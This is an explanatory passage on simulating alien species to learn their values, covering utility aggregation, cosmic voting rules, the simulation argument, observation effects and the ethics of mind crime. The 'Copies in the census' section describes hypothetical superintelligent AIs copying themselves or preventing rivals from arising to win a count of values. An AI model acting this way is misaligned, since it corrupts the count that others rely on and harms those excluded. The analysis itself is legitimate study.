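The investigators will never describe a species' wants perfectly, so they need to know how much harm a small mistake would do. If Yudkowsky is right that values are fragile, a small mistake could ruin almost everything, but Oesterheld notes that Yudkowsky does not specify how accurate a description has to be. Oesterheld admits that his own milder view of such mistakes may reflect his values, which are mostly about preventing suffering. Someone who cared most about art and discovery might find a universe of repeated pleasure nearly as bad as an empty one.

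Yudkowsky was thinking about how to make an AI care about human values. Civilisations that want to cooperate with distant species already have a reason to care about those species' values, and only need to learn what they are. They are also concerned with the values of many species rather than one.

How much this helps depends on which of Oesterheld's two maps of values is more accurate. In the first, values form scattered clusters, with human values in one and utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise total welfare, in another. The gaps between clusters contain values that hardly anyone holds, such as wanting as many paperclips as possible. In the second, values form a single compact region, where acting on a slightly wrong estimate of others' values still benefits someone.

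Oesterheld gives a reason to expect the gaps to fill. On Earth, many people hold most of the moral views of the Bible, and many hold most of those of the Quran, but few hold an even mixture of the two. That gap looks like an accident of history. If the Bible had included a fast during Ramadan, people would now live by a combination of views that hardly anyone holds today. In a large enough universe, such histories happen somewhere.

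Whether near misses benefit someone often enough depends on how many ways values can vary. Suppose a set of values consists of answers to yes-or-no questions, and a trillion civilisations answer them at random. Twenty questions allow about a million sets of answers, so about a million civilisations hold each set, and a near miss always benefits someone. Sixty questions allow about a billion billion sets, and only about one set in a million is held by any civilisation. If help still works with up to five wrong answers out of sixty, an attempt will benefit, on average, only about five of the trillion civilisations. Evolution does not pick answers at random, so real civilisations would cluster around some sets of values and be sparse around others. A comparative study could estimate how much they cluster by checking how well some of a species' wants predict the rest.

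Even a crowded map doesn't help anyone who wants to benefit the Tarn in particular, because a near miss might delight a thousand other species and still leave the Tarn with a moon they hate.

### Adding up what many species want

Now suppose the investigators know what several species want and have to choose one policy for all of them. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about such compromises. (His proof contained an error, which later writers repaired.) In the version that Oesterheld uses, each species has a utility function, *u*, which scores outcomes, and it judges a gamble by its average score, weighted by probability. The compromise has a utility function too, *u*\*, and judges gambles in the same way. The theorem needs only one further condition: if every species likes gamble P at least as much as gamble Q, the compromise must rank P at least as high as Q. It then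 follows that, apart from the choice of zero point and unit,

*u*\* = λ₁*u*₁ + λ₂*u*₂ + … + λₙ*u*ₙ,

where each λ is a fixed weight that is zero or more.

In rough outline, if every species is indifferent between two gambles, the condition requires the compromise to score them equally, so its score can depend only on the species' scores. A 50% chance of an outcome counts for half as much as the outcome itself, both for each species and for the compromise. This rules out squaring the scores or multiplying them together, so the compromise has to multiply each species' score by a fixed weight and add the results.

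Harsanyi's result has a consequence that some people reject. If two species with equal weights and equal scores each want sole control of a moon, the sum is the same whether the investigators give the moon to one of them outright or toss a coin for it. Anyone who thinks the coin toss is fairer has to give up one of Harsanyi's assumptions.

The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. The investigators could give themselves a weight of 1 and everyone else zero, and the theorem would still hold. Equal weights wouldn't solve the problem, because utility has no natural unit. A species that scores its best outcome at 10 and its worst at 0 has the same preferences as one that scores them at 1,000 and 0, but the second would have a hundred times as much influence on the sum.

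An example shows how much this matters. The investigators are choosing between four plans for a moon. The Tarn want it bare and dislike all the other plans equally. The Oss, an invented species, like anything green. The Vell, also invented, want cities. They put up with bare ground, which they could build on later, slightly prefer forests, which provide timber, and hate ponds. The first three columns of figures give the species' scores, and the last three give the total for each plan under three ways of combining them:

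| Plan | Tarn | Oss | Vell | Equal weights | Range normalisation | Variance normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it bare | 10 | 0 | 20 | 30 | 1.20 | **2.84** |
| Grow forests | 0 | 10 | 25 | 35 | **1.25** | 2.66 |
| Build cities | 0 | 0 | 100 | **100** | 1.00 | 2.63 |
| Dig algae ponds | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

With equal weights, the investigators build cities if they add the raw scores, but only because they happened to record the Vell's scores on a larger scale. *Range normalisation* divides each species' scores by the gap between its best and worst plan, so that every species' scores run from 0 to 1, and forests win. *Variance normalisation* instead divides them by their standard deviation, which measures how much they typically vary from plan to plan. The standard deviation is 4.3 for the Tarn, 5 for the Oss and 38 for the Vell. The Tarn gain influence relative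 to the Oss because only one of the four plans makes any difference to them, and the moon stays bare.

Oesterheld thinks range normalisation can be unfair to agents like the Tarn, who care overwhelmingly about something they can rarely get. They would have hardly any influence on most decisions, so they would have little reason to join the compromise. Variance normalisation makes up for this by making the rare chances to benefit such agents count for more, as *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* explains. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with reducing suffering, published this commentary on Oesterheld's paper. Oesterheld also cites a result by Owen Cotton-Barratt that, under certain assumptions, only variance normalisation gives every participant the same voting power.

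But variance normalisation depends on how the investigators list the plans. Suppose they add a fifth plan, to leave the moon bare except for a plaque, which every species scores the same as leaving it bare. Two plans now please the Tarn, so their scores vary more and the method gives them less weight. The totals become 2.62 for either bare moon, 2.76 for forests and 2.89 for cities, so cities replace a bare moon as the winner even though no species cares about the plaque. To prevent this, the investigators would have to decide how likely each plan is to be a real option, or group similar plans together. Duplicates don't affect range normalisation, but adding one terrible plan can widen a species' range and reduce its influence over the choice between the other plans.

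None of these methods guarantees that everyone benefits. If there were a thousand identical moons and the scores added up from moon to moon, any fixed weights would lead to the same plan for every moon, unless two plans tied. Oesterheld finds the same problem when three players with different tastes share cake. Whatever the weights, at least one player gets none unless there is a tie. Dividing the moons between several plans would be easier if a species valued each extra bare moon less than the last.

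Oesterheld prefers weights that give every participant the same expected gain compared with no compromise. Choosing them still requires a way to compare gains between species. If such weights exist, a mistake in the comparison would divide the gains unevenly, but everyone would still gain something. The investigators would also have to know what each species could get without a compromise. Oesterheld is unsure whether "without a compromise" should mean that nobody cooperates or that only the species in question stays out.

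### When to fix the weights

Once the investigators know what each species wants, they also know which weights they would benefit from. Another of Oesterheld's examples shows why agreeing on the weights earlier may be better. Two agents will each control half the output of a cake machine tomorrow. One likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite taste. Each can keep its share or send the other a share 20% larger. Neither knows yet which flavour the machine makes.

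Suppose both flavours are equally likely, and a share of an agent's less favoured cake is worth 1 to it. If both agents keep their own cake, each can expect 1.5. If they agree today to give their utilities equal weight, whoever likes the flavour better will get all the cake and the other will get none, and each can expect 2.2. But if they wait until they know the flavour, the agent who likes it less will refuse to give everything away. They may then settle on weights that make them exchange shares, which is worth an average of 1.8. Both therefore do best by committing today.

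A civilisation that surveys evolved species before choosing weights is like the agents who wait. If the survey shows that its values are rare, it will be tempted to favour one vote per value system, and if they are common, one vote per civilisation. CLR illustrates a related mistake with two invented groups. The Straightforwardists have popular goals, so they favour a rough rule of doing whatever most value systems like. The Complicatedists have unusual goals, so they favour taking great care that nobody loses out. Each group expects distant agents to reason as it does, but its reason for choosing its rule applies only to groups in the same position, so it can't count on others to choose the same rule.

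### One civilisation, one vote?

Weights can also depend on the size or standing of whoever holds the values. Bostrom lists several possible voting rules for a cosmic host. Each would require the investigators to measure something different:

| Who gets more votes | What the investigators would have to measure |
|---|---|
| One vote per person | How many individuals there are, and which beings count as persons |
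| One vote per country | How each species divides itself politically |
| One vote per civilisation | How many civilisations hold each set of values, and where one ends and the next begins |
| One vote per joule of free energy | How much usable energy each civilisation controls |
| One vote per int8 operation, a simple calculation on small whole numbers | How much computing each civilisation does |
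| Earlier civilisations | When each one arose |
| More powerful civilisations | What each one could do, including to the others |
| Civilisations with certain kinds of preferences | What each one wants, and which wants qualify |

Suppose 99 civilisations each occupy one planetary system and want moons left bare, while one occupies a thousand systems and wants them settled. Bare moons get 99% of the vote if each civilisation has one vote, but only 9% if votes are proportional to energy and every system supplies the same amount. A simulation study could estimate the share under equal votes from how often each value evolves and survives. To estimate the share under energy-weighted votes, it would also have to predict how far each kind of civilisation spreads, which is much harder.

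Some of the other quantities are harder to measure than they look. A civilisation of digital minds could gain votes under the first rule by copying its citizens, and under the computing rule by running pointless calculations. The Tarn might have no countries, or one for every burrow. "Earlier" also needs a definition, because if no signal could have travelled from the start of one civilisation to the start of the other, observers moving at different speeds can disagree about which came first. Everyone could agree to count from the Big Bang, though. Energy is probably the easiest to estimate from outside, because a civilisation that uses a lot of it gives off waste heat. This makes investigators more likely to use energy, but doesn't show that it would be fair.

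Bostrom warns newcomers against insisting on whichever rule they find fairest, because the existing cosmic order may already have one. If the investigators accept this, they need to find out which voting rule other civilisations use before they can count the votes. If no such rule exists, they could look for policies that win under most of the rules. In the example, leaving some moons bare and settling the rest might do well under both rules.

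A species whose wants nobody can predict has little influence, even if those wants are given a fair weight. Suppose the investigators think a species is equally likely to want moons left bare and to want them settled, and that it would care just as strongly either way. The two possibilities cancel out, so the species has no influence on the decision, however large its weight. If the investigators become 75% sure that it wants the moons bare, it has half the influence that certainty would give it. Species that resemble the investigators, or that are easy to simulate, would have more influence than others with the same weight because their wants are easier to predict.

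## What happens if those being studied suspect it?

A species that can build radio telescopes can also think of simulation studies. Once the Tarn do, they may wonder whether they are in one, and change what they do and say in case somebody is watching.

### The simulation argument

Bostrom's 2003 paper gives them grounds for suspicion. It compares the number of people in simulated histories with the number in real ones. Among people at roughly humanity's stage of development, the simulated fraction is

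f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) / (f_P × f_I × N + 1).

Here f_P is the fraction of civilisations at that stage that survive to technological maturity, f_I is the fraction of mature civilisations interested in simulating such histories, and N is the average number of histories an interested civilisation runs. Their product is the number of simulated histories per real history, and the 1 stands for that real history.

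A mature civilisation could simulate an enormous number of histories. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisations reach maturity, almost no mature ones are interested in running such simulations, or almost everyone with experiences like ours is simulated. His principle of indifference implies that someone who knows that 90% of people with experiences like hers are simulated, but nothing about which group she is in, should be 90% confident that she is simulated.

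Bostrom wrote about ancestor-simulations, but his argument also applies to simulated surveys of unknown species. Suppose one in a hundred species at the Tarn's stage reaches maturity, and one in ten of those carries out a study. If an average study contains 100 histories that reach the Tarn's stage, there are 0.01 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.1 simulated histories for each real one, and the Tarn should think it 9% likely that they are simulated. The probability rises to 91% with 10,000 histories per study and 99.9% with a million. The formula assumes that a simulated history contains as many people as an average real one. Bostrom and Marcin Kulczycki published a correction in 2011 for cases where the populations differ.

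Even a few simulations of humanity might leave people seriously unsure whether they were in one. In the forum discussion *Are we so good to simulate*, one participant doubts that a civilisation with finite resources would choose this project from the vast number that need few resources. Another, who expects simulations for science and for acausal trade, replies that a few would be enough to create this uncertainty because there is only one real humanity, as far as we know.

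Bostrom puts the probability that humans are simulated at around 20%, according to Harris's *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*.

### Could the Tarn know that they are real?

Brian Weatherson's *Are You a Sim?* (2003) argues against the principle of indifference. If 90% of Tarn have grey fur, a Tarn who can see her own fur should go by what she sees, not by the percentage. Similarly, a real Tarn might have evidence that she is real, such as having eyes made of cells. Bostrom and the philosopher David Chalmers reply that people in a sufficiently detailed simulation have real eyes too, so having them is no evidence either way.

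Birch (2012) raises a different objection in *On the 'Simulation Argument' and Selective Scepticism*, pointing out that the argument relies on our evidence about the physical limits of computers while doubting our evidence about what we are made of. If the Tarn are simulated, the physics they have measured may be nothing like the physics of the world that contains the computer.

Thomas (2021), in *Simulation Expectation*, offers a way round this. The Tarn should first assume that they are real, in which case their physics is sound, and then ask how many simulated Tarn to expect for each real one. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance of none and a 10% chance of a hundred. The expected number is ten, and Thomas proves that the odds that they are simulated are then at least ten to one. In this case, "there are no simulations and I am real" is nine times as likely as "there are simulations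 and I am real", which is a hundredth as likely as "there are simulations and I am in one". The three possibilities are therefore in the ratio 9 : 1 : 100, so the odds that they are simulated are 100 to 10, or ten to one.

The conclusion is surprising because the Tarn thought simulations unlikely. It also requires that they have no other strong evidence on the question. Thomas considers whether the universe being billions of years old and mostly lifeless is such evidence. Simulators would probably leave most of it out, so anyone who knew that the universe really was vast would have good evidence of being real. Thomas tentatively answers that people may know only that it looks vast, which is equally true in a good simulation. This is hard to refute, but it brings back some of the scepticism that Birch complained about.

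### The dispute over self-indication

Thomas's 10% is the chance of simulations assuming the Tarn are real. If it were instead the chance the Tarn would give before considering whether they are real, the answer would depend on which of the two rules from Shulman and Bostrom's numbered-rooms example they used.

Under the self-sampling assumption, a Tarn reasons as if she were picked at random from all the Tarn that exist. There is a 10% chance that simulations exist, and if they do, 100 of every 101 Tarn are simulated, so the chance that she is simulated is about 9.9%. The self-indication assumption gives extra weight to the possibility with more Tarn in it. That multiplies the odds that simulations exist by 101 and raises the chance that she is simulated to 91%, which matches Thomas's ten to one. Someone who prefers self-sampling can therefore resist Thomas's argument by rejecting his starting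 figure. Under self-sampling, if the Tarn are real, the chance that simulations exist is only about 0.1%, because the Tarn would probably be simulated if simulations existed.

Self-indication can outweigh almost any evidence. Critics illustrate this with a philosopher who must choose between two physical theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. She keeps betting on the theory with more observers, and mortgages her house to do so when the evidence favours the other by a million to one. Some defenders accept that she reasons correctly but argue that self-sampling is worse, because it implies that a species should expect to die out fairly soon. If trillions of Tarn were still to come, it would be a remarkable coincidence to be among the first.

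The absence of visible aliens suggests that something stops nearly all planets from producing civilisations that spread between the stars. Self-indication favours an obstacle that still lies ahead of the Tarn, because more species can then reach their stage. Xu argues in *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, which draws on interviews with Carl Shulman, that simulations weaken this inference. If simulated Tarn can greatly outnumber real ones, self-indication favours universes in which some civilisation got past the obstacle and built the computers to run the simulations.

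Nobody has settled this dispute, so investigators can't work out how suspicious a rational species would be. They would have to find out how suspicious each species actually was.

### Behaving for an audience

Humans behave differently when others may be watching. Oesterheld recounts that when Hofstadter tried his cooperation game on twenty people, fourteen defected. One of the six cooperators, Charles Brenner, said that he did not want to go on record as a defector in an international journal. Oesterheld also cites an experiment in which a video image of another participant affected whether people cooperated.

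Suppose 30% of simulated species want to leave lifeless moons bare for the moons' own sake. If half of the others leave them bare because they think an observer might reward restraint, the investigators will record 65% as having this preference. Another species might guess that observers admire expansion, and settle a moon it would rather have left alone. These errors need not cancel out, since each species' guess will depend on its own ideas about gods and strangers.

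The investigators could measure the effect of suspicion by running a saved history many times in two versions, one in which a Tarn philosopher publishes the simulation argument and one in which she doesn't. If 65% of the first set end with a bare moon and 30% of the second, suspicion accounts for the difference. The investigators should use the first figure to predict what the real Tarn will do, since the real Tarn can't rule out being simulated either, and the second to learn what they would choose if they didn't suspect an audience.

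Asking the Tarn directly is even riskier, because lying is easier for them than giving up a moon. Investigators who can read a simulated Tarn's beliefs could at least check whether she suspects an observer. But if Tarn parents leave moons bare to impress a simulator and teach their children that settling moons is shameful, their grandchildren may sincerely believe it.

Fear could hide a species' ambitions too. Thomas quotes Peter Jenkins, who argued that simulators would probably end a simulation around the time its inhabitants could run simulations of their own, and that planning beyond that date would be futile. A species that believed this might restrict its own technology to stay alive. If the Tarn gave up building computers for this reason, investigators could easily mistake their fear for a lack of curiosity.

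Paul Almond, whose work Oesterheld discusses, describes a subtler motive. A civilisation that treats its own choices as evidence might run many simulations, treat the inhabitants kindly and give them an afterlife, because this would make it more likely that it is itself in such a simulation. An outside observer would see this as benevolence. Oesterheld points out that the tactic may achieve little, because if each civilisation can run vastly more simulations than there are real civilisations, nearly everyone is simulated whatever any one of them decides.

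### Acting for a third party

A species may also adjust its behaviour to suit a civilisation that isn't studying it. In the case from Bostrom's 2024 paper, one member of the cosmic host wants an individual to act in a certain way because another member will model that individual and respond.

The species from the moon example can play these parts. The Oss (A) love forests, including those in the region the Vell (B) control. The Vell would happily cut their forests down, but they have decided to keep them if young species generally spare their own forests, since those species may one day be neighbours who object. The Oss therefore want the Tarn (h) to spare forests, even if the Oss don't care about the Tarn's trees. Suppose the Oss reward this by leaving some of their own moons bare. If the Tarn work out the arrangement, they may commit to sparing forests for the sake of those moons. The Vell's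 model will correctly predict that the Tarn spare forests, but the Vell will be wrong if they infer that the Tarn like trees.

Such arrangements would make a survey harder to interpret, because a common practice might reflect what one influential civilisation rewards rather than what the species that follow the practice want. To tell the two apart, the Vell would have to simulate Tarn who had never thought of the Oss.

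### A test of generosity

In a thought experiment from 2018, people fear that they will fail to build an AI that does what they want. They simulate a planet, restarting the simulation as often as necessary, until evolution produces a civilisation slightly less advanced than their own. They then show that civilisation the real world and hand over control of it. If every civilisation did this, each would give up its own world and gain another, which might be better for all of them than running a 10% risk of extinction.

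Ruthless civilisations would keep their own worlds and take any others they were given, so the makers would test each simulated civilisation and release it only if it would hand over its own world in the same way. If one civilisation in ten passes, they will need about ten attempts. They might not have to simulate a whole population, because fewer than 100,000 people making the relevant decisions could be enough.

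The test requires subjects who think they are in the real world. The makers could evolve them in any convenient way, but would then have to put them somewhere with a plausible sky and fossil record. Otherwise the subjects might be generous only because they recognised the test.

Even a perfect disguise would not remove the suspicion, because a civilisation about to hand over its world can't tell whether it is the maker or the subject. A generous maker would lose everything, while a generous subject would be released. A selfish civilisation that valued its own world and its release equally would therefore be generous whenever it thought it more than 50% likely to be the subject. In the proposal, this counts as an advantage because it gives even a causal decision theorist a reason to be kind. But it also makes the test a poor measure of kindness. Selfish civilisations will fail if they put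 the chance of being the subject at 20%, but will pass along with everyone else if they put it at 80%. Even according to the proposal, much depends on whether subjects can look kind and defect later.

Critics have focused on the need for nested simulations. A civilisation that would hand its world to just anyone is no better than a random successor, so the makers need one that would run the same test on its own simulated civilisation, and so on. This chain of complete simulations cannot continue indefinitely, because each civilisation has less computing power than the one simulating it. So the makers would have to predict the decisive choice from an incomplete simulation, which requires an understanding of alien societies that might be as hard to acquire as control over AI.

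One answer is that makers who could replay evolution could also try thousands of variations and recruit some of the aliens to explain how their society makes decisions. They could fake the results of large computations too, since simulating a person who thinks she has seen a giant computer's output takes little more computing power than simulating the person alone. This would avoid much of the computation, but each faked result is something else a suspicious subject might notice.

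Other critics doubt that passing the test shows enough about a civilisation's values. A civilisation might be scrupulous about handing over worlds and still fill its own new world with things its makers would find worthless. The scheme is proposed only as a fallback, because people who build an AI that does what they want can keep thinking about what they want.

### The donation ladder

Suspicion can also support cooperation. Oesterheld's *donation ladder* is a long line of players who reason alike and care only about their own money. Each can take $2 or give $5 to the next player, without knowing their own position in the line. A player who gives has evidence that the player before her gave too, so she can expect $5 instead of $2. If their choices always match, she should give if she is more than 40% confident that there is a player before her, because 0.4 × $5 is $2.

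Now suppose everyone learns their position. The first player has nobody in front of her, so she takes the $2. The second can predict this, so her own choice is no evidence of what she will receive, and she takes the $2 as well. The third can predict the second's choice and reasons the same way, and so on down the line. Nobody gives anything, which leaves everyone except the first player worse off than if no one had learned their position.

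Oesterheld notes that simulators and the people they simulate are in a similar position. The simulators can do a lot for these people, who can do almost nothing in return. A civilisation that suspects it is simulated has a reason to treat its own simulated creatures well, because doing so is evidence that its own simulators are equally kind. If it proved that nobody was simulating it, it would lose that reason. Bostrom similarly says that some prudential reasons to follow cosmic norms may depend on uncertainties that a better-informed civilisation would no longer have.

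A civilisation that runs simulations learns something about its own position, but less than one might expect. Bostrom and Preston Greene have claimed that people about to run vast numbers of simulations should become confident that they are simulated. Thomas disagrees, and cites an argument by the philosopher Peter Lewis. Suppose one real world runs 100 simulated worlds, each of which runs 100 more. Of the 10,101 worlds, 10,000 contain no simulations. A civilisation that finds simulations in its own world learns that it is not at the bottom level, and the odds that it is simulated fall from 10,100 to 1 to 100 to 1. In this example it should still think it is simulated, though less confidently than before.

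As in the postal worker's story, the players could protect themselves by committing in advance, or by following a decision theory that sticks to whatever policy looked best beforehand. Oesterheld adds that players far down the line might avoid thinking about the first player, though the first player could hardly do the same. Human behaviour fits the general pattern. In experiments by Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, 97% of players defected in a prisoner's dilemma when they knew the other player had defected, and 84% did when they knew the other had cooperated. When they didn't know what the other had done, only 63% defected. Oesterheld says evidential reasoning could explain this, although the usual explanation is that people are irrational.

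Civilisations might hide so that none of them learns which is strongest. If they all announced their strength, the strongest would discover that it had nothing to fear and no reason to be kind. An investigating civilisation that relied on telescopes would miss the species that hid, which might be the ones most interested in cooperation.

### Copies in the census

Civilisations that expect somebody to count their values have a reason to influence the count. Suppose a hundred civilisations arise separately and each builds one superintelligent AI. Ninety-nine of the AIs want moons left bare, and one wants them settled. If the investigators give every AI one vote, the one that wants moons settled can make 900 copies of itself and win with 90% of the vote. The others could respond by making copies too. In his 2014 paper, Bostrom warns that such a contest might use up as many resources as the winner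 stood to gain.

He raises the problem in connection with porous values, where the designers want their AI to care what fraction of distant AIs build a certain file. He proposes counting only AIs of independent origin, meaning those whose existence did not result, directly or indirectly, from another superintelligence's actions. The 900 copies are then excluded, and settlement's share of the vote returns to 1%. A simulation study that starts every run on a separate planet and counts each planet once has a similar safeguard.

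Even with the filter, an AI would have an incentive to stop rivals from arising. If the AI that wants moons settled prevented 50 of the others from existing, its share would double to 2%. Bostrom expects this to cause less trouble than copying, since most rivals would arise too far away for anyone to prevent. But an AI that saw even a small chance of success might try, for example by interfering with the birth of new universes.

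The AI doing the counting could also be tempted to improve the result by preventing the existence of AIs that would not build the file. Bostrom therefore suggests that it leave out any AI it could have affected, including any whose existence it could have allowed or prevented. This slightly raises the chance that no AIs are left to count, and it does not address interference between distant AIs.

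Designers might want to go further and favour AIs whose makers resembled their own species. Bostrom explains why one obvious method fails. Suppose the Tarn build an AI that rewards any distant AI for producing a copy of the Tarn genome, hoping that only AIs built by Tarn-like species will know it. Nobody else will have that genome unless the universe is large enough to contain other Tarn. But a universe that large will also contain countless other species making the same offer for their own genomes, so an AI of any origin could write out almost any plausible genome and collect a reward from somebody.

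The independent-origin filter can also exclude civilisations that should be counted. Suppose Tarn settlers leave home after their species has built its first superintelligence, and over ten million years their descendants become a different species with different wants. If the superintelligence helped to launch the settlers' ships, any AI the descendants build will exist partly because of it, so the filter will exclude that AI. To include it, the investigators would have to decide how different a descendant must be before it stops counting as a copy. If they announced that threshold, civilisations would know how much to alter their own copies to get them counted.

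## Would it be wrong to run such simulations?

Suppose the investigators want to know whether starving Tarn would still share their grain. They could simulate a famine, but they may learn nothing about real Tarn if the simulation is crude. If it is accurate enough to trust, the simulated Tarn may really be hungry, and the investigators would then be starving people to learn what Tarn want.

The philosopher Preston Greene argues that accurate simulations tend to be harmful. Simulated people who behave as real people would must run on processes that nearly match those of a human mind, so we should expect them to be conscious. IEET's 2013 essay *Abolition and the Simulation Argument* similarly argues that a society committed to ending suffering could not accurately re-create the present era, because the re-creation would have to include the suffering.

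### Could a simulated Tarn feel anything?

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) accept *substrate independence*, the view that a mind can run on silicon as well as on neurons if the system carries out the right kind of computation. They conclude that a sufficiently faithful software copy of a human brain would be conscious.

John Searle objected that a computer simulating a hurricane does not get wet, so a computer simulating a brain need not have experiences. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) supports a version of this view that Lerchner published the same year. Lerchner argues that a physical process counts as computation only because an observer interprets it that way, and that consciousness needs the right physical dynamics, just as a storm needs actual pressure and moisture. On this account, a machine could in principle have those dynamics,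 but a program that only describes them would not be enough.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) replies that some things remain real when turned into software. Digital money is still money, though a digital tikka masala is not a meal. Experience is like money in this respect if it depends on how the brain routes and monitors information, but like the curry if it depends on brain chemistry. The hurricane argument relies on the assumption that experience depends on chemistry. The comparison with money doesn't prove otherwise, so the question remains open.

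*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) proposes testing whether a simulation is conscious by checking whether the machine physically has the relevant causal organisation, so that its parts respond to interference as a brain's would. By this test, a film of a brain is not conscious, and neither is a table that lists the right answers. The investigators need something close to this organisation anyway, because they want to shorten the winters or change a belief and see how the Tarn react, and for an unknown species they have no list of answers to copy.

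More experts accept than reject the possibility of conscious machines. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) cites a survey in which about 50% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards consciousness in future AI systems, while 22% rejected it or leaned against it. In a survey of consciousness scientists, 67% thought machines could be conscious and 12% did not. Bradley and Saad think it reasonable to give a simulated human brain at least a 50% chance of being conscious and having moral interests. They think it unreasonable to give less than a 1% chance that its interests matter as much as an ordinary human's.

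People might also create conscious simulations without realising it. In his 2023 report, Saad gives a 60% chance that large simulations with conscious minds will become feasible within a century, if technological progress continues. If they do become feasible, he gives a 40% chance that people will run them on a large scale while believing that nobody inside is conscious. The combined chance is about one in four.

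*Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) points out that agents tend to evaluate their options, and that evaluation may be what makes an experience pleasant or unpleasant. If so, many conscious agents can suffer, whereas a conscious being that never felt good or bad might have little at stake. The simulations couldn't avoid this risk by leaving out evaluation, because they are meant to study how agents evaluate their options.

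Removing consciousness might not solve the problem either. In *Artificial Persons*, Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) start from John Rawls's political conception of a person, which requires the capacities for a sense of justice and a conception of the good. They argue that neither capacity requires feeling. An accurate but unconscious Tarn, with settled views about fair shares and lifeless moons, might have both. These capacities have to persist, so a model that exists for a few minutes to answer one question would have a weaker claim to personhood than a member of a simulated society. Someone who thinks only feeling matters can reject the argument by rejecting Rawls's conception.

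### Mind crime

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom used the term *mind crime* for the mistreatment of minds inside a computation. Grace (2014) discusses one example in *Superintelligence 12*, an AI that simulates people to learn about human psychology and then quickly destroys them. A study of the Tarn could easily fit that description.

Arbital's *Mindcrime*, an article on a reference site about AI safety, explains how this could happen by accident. The best way to predict a person may be to build a model so detailed that it is a person. The model can suffer even if it is a different person from the original, with different experiences. A civilisation could therefore create Tarn just by thinking in enough detail about how they might have evolved. It might also consider thousands of possible versions of each Tarn, so its victims could far outnumber the real species.

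Saad describes many other ways in which simulations could cause suffering on a catastrophic scale. Players might send conscious soldiers into battle in computer games, companies might keep simulated workers anxious because anxious workers produce more, and sadists might create victims nobody else could see. Well-meaning researchers could also cause such suffering, because a survey needs many simulations. His list includes replaying evolutionary history to find out whether creatures like us could easily have evolved different moral beliefs. He also counts this project among the possible benefits of simulation, because the answer would help show whether evolution gave us any reason to trust our own beliefs.

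### The animals that come first

Simulated evolution is the hardest case to defend, because a run that starts with early animals contains hundreds of millions of years of predation, disease and hunger before any species can hold the views being studied. The philosopher Guy Kahane puts the number of sentient beings that have suffered during evolution on Earth in the quadrillions, or perhaps quintillions. Ten thousand similar histories would contain between 10¹⁹ and 10²² such beings. If insects can suffer, these figures are far too low, because about 10¹⁹ insects are alive on Earth at any moment.

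Runs that never produce an intelligent species can contain as much suffering as those that do. If one history in a thousand succeeds, the investigators must run about a thousand histories of animal life for each species they can question. They cannot simply delete the parasites and famines, since these may have shaped what the survivors want.

Tomasik's *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?* (2014) argues that if animals deserve moral consideration, so do artificial agents that resemble them. Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. BioEdge quotes his advice to assume that a simulated brain could have the same mental properties as the original. By that standard, a survey of evolved species would be an animal experiment far larger than any humans have carried out. But the rule works best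 for a close copy of a real mouse. A creature that evolved inside a coarse program has no original, so the investigators would have to judge from its internal workings whether it could suffer.

### Could the investigators avoid the harm?

A coarse enough model contains nobody who could be harmed. In Popular Science's *What are the ethics of creating new life in a simulated universe?*, Sandberg gives the example of a government that compares two health systems by simulating both, which is fine as long as none of the simulated people are conscious. Waibel and colleagues learned about altruism from robots with only 33 genes each. Coarse models can therefore answer some questions about how wants evolve, but the investigators need to know when a model has become detailed enough to contain someone who could be harmed.

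Arbital describes a possible test, called a *nonperson predicate*, that would examine a program and return either "definitely not a person" or "don't know". It must never clear a person, but it must clear some programs detailed enough to be useful. Such a test is hard to design. Even a model of gravity could contain a mind, because a large enough system of orbiting bodies could work as a computer. A search for the most accurate permitted model would also tend to find whatever person-like programs the test had missed. The investigators could ask an AI to predict what philosophers would say about personhood after a thousand years of thought, but the AI might simulate the philosophers to make the prediction.

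A critic in the article's discussion replies that an AI with a rough understanding of what people object to could avoid the obvious cases and ask about the doubtful ones. This would work for investigators who can do without the doubtful models. But investigators who want to know what a Tarn would think after long reflection probably need those models.

Saad suggests that some experiments could use subjects who have only pleasant experiences. That might work for testing a drug, but a Tarn who had never felt cold would be a poor guide to a species that evolved through thirty-year winters. The investigators could instead watch for signs of pain and intervene, but they would have to tell pain from pleasure in an alien brain, the same difficulty they had in telling desire from dread. Saad notes that OpenAI once made a mistake of this kind when it accidentally reversed a sign and trained a language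 model to produce text that was as negative as possible.

Starting the simulation late would leave out most of the animals. Bostrom puts the number of people in human history at about 100 billion. By Kahane's figures, at least ten thousand sentient beings suffered during evolution for each of those people, and perhaps ten million. But a late start requires a working model of a Tarn, and building one might be cruel. Bradley and Saad imagine a company that creates a simulated human, Emma, by combining thousands of brain scans and correcting the result by trial and error. She spends the equivalent of about a million years in states like dreaming or psychosis before she can think coherently. If the investigators can't reach the Tarn, they have no brains to scan, so they would have to invent the species or evolve it at least once.

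Running fewer histories is the simplest way to reduce the harm, since runs that are unlikely to change the decision add suffering for almost no benefit. Ending a history already running is harder to justify, because it kills everyone in it. Saad notes that a world's last generation will have its lives cut short whenever the end comes, and that shutdown could be better than a future full of suffering. The second point might justify ending a history of permanent war, but not one in which the Tarn are thriving and the investigators have lost interest. But if the investigators end all the miserable histories, they will learn only what fortunate species want.

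Advanced civilisations could instead save the simulated inhabitants and give them good lives after the study. Bostrom and Shulman recommend preserving copies of early AI systems for a similar reason, so that people can compensate them later. For human-like minds, this would take little computing power. The planet-sized computer could give everyone in a simulated human history another thousand years of life in about 0.0003 seconds. Caring for quintillions of animals would take more computing power, and it is hard to say what a good life after the study would be for some of them, such as mayflies.

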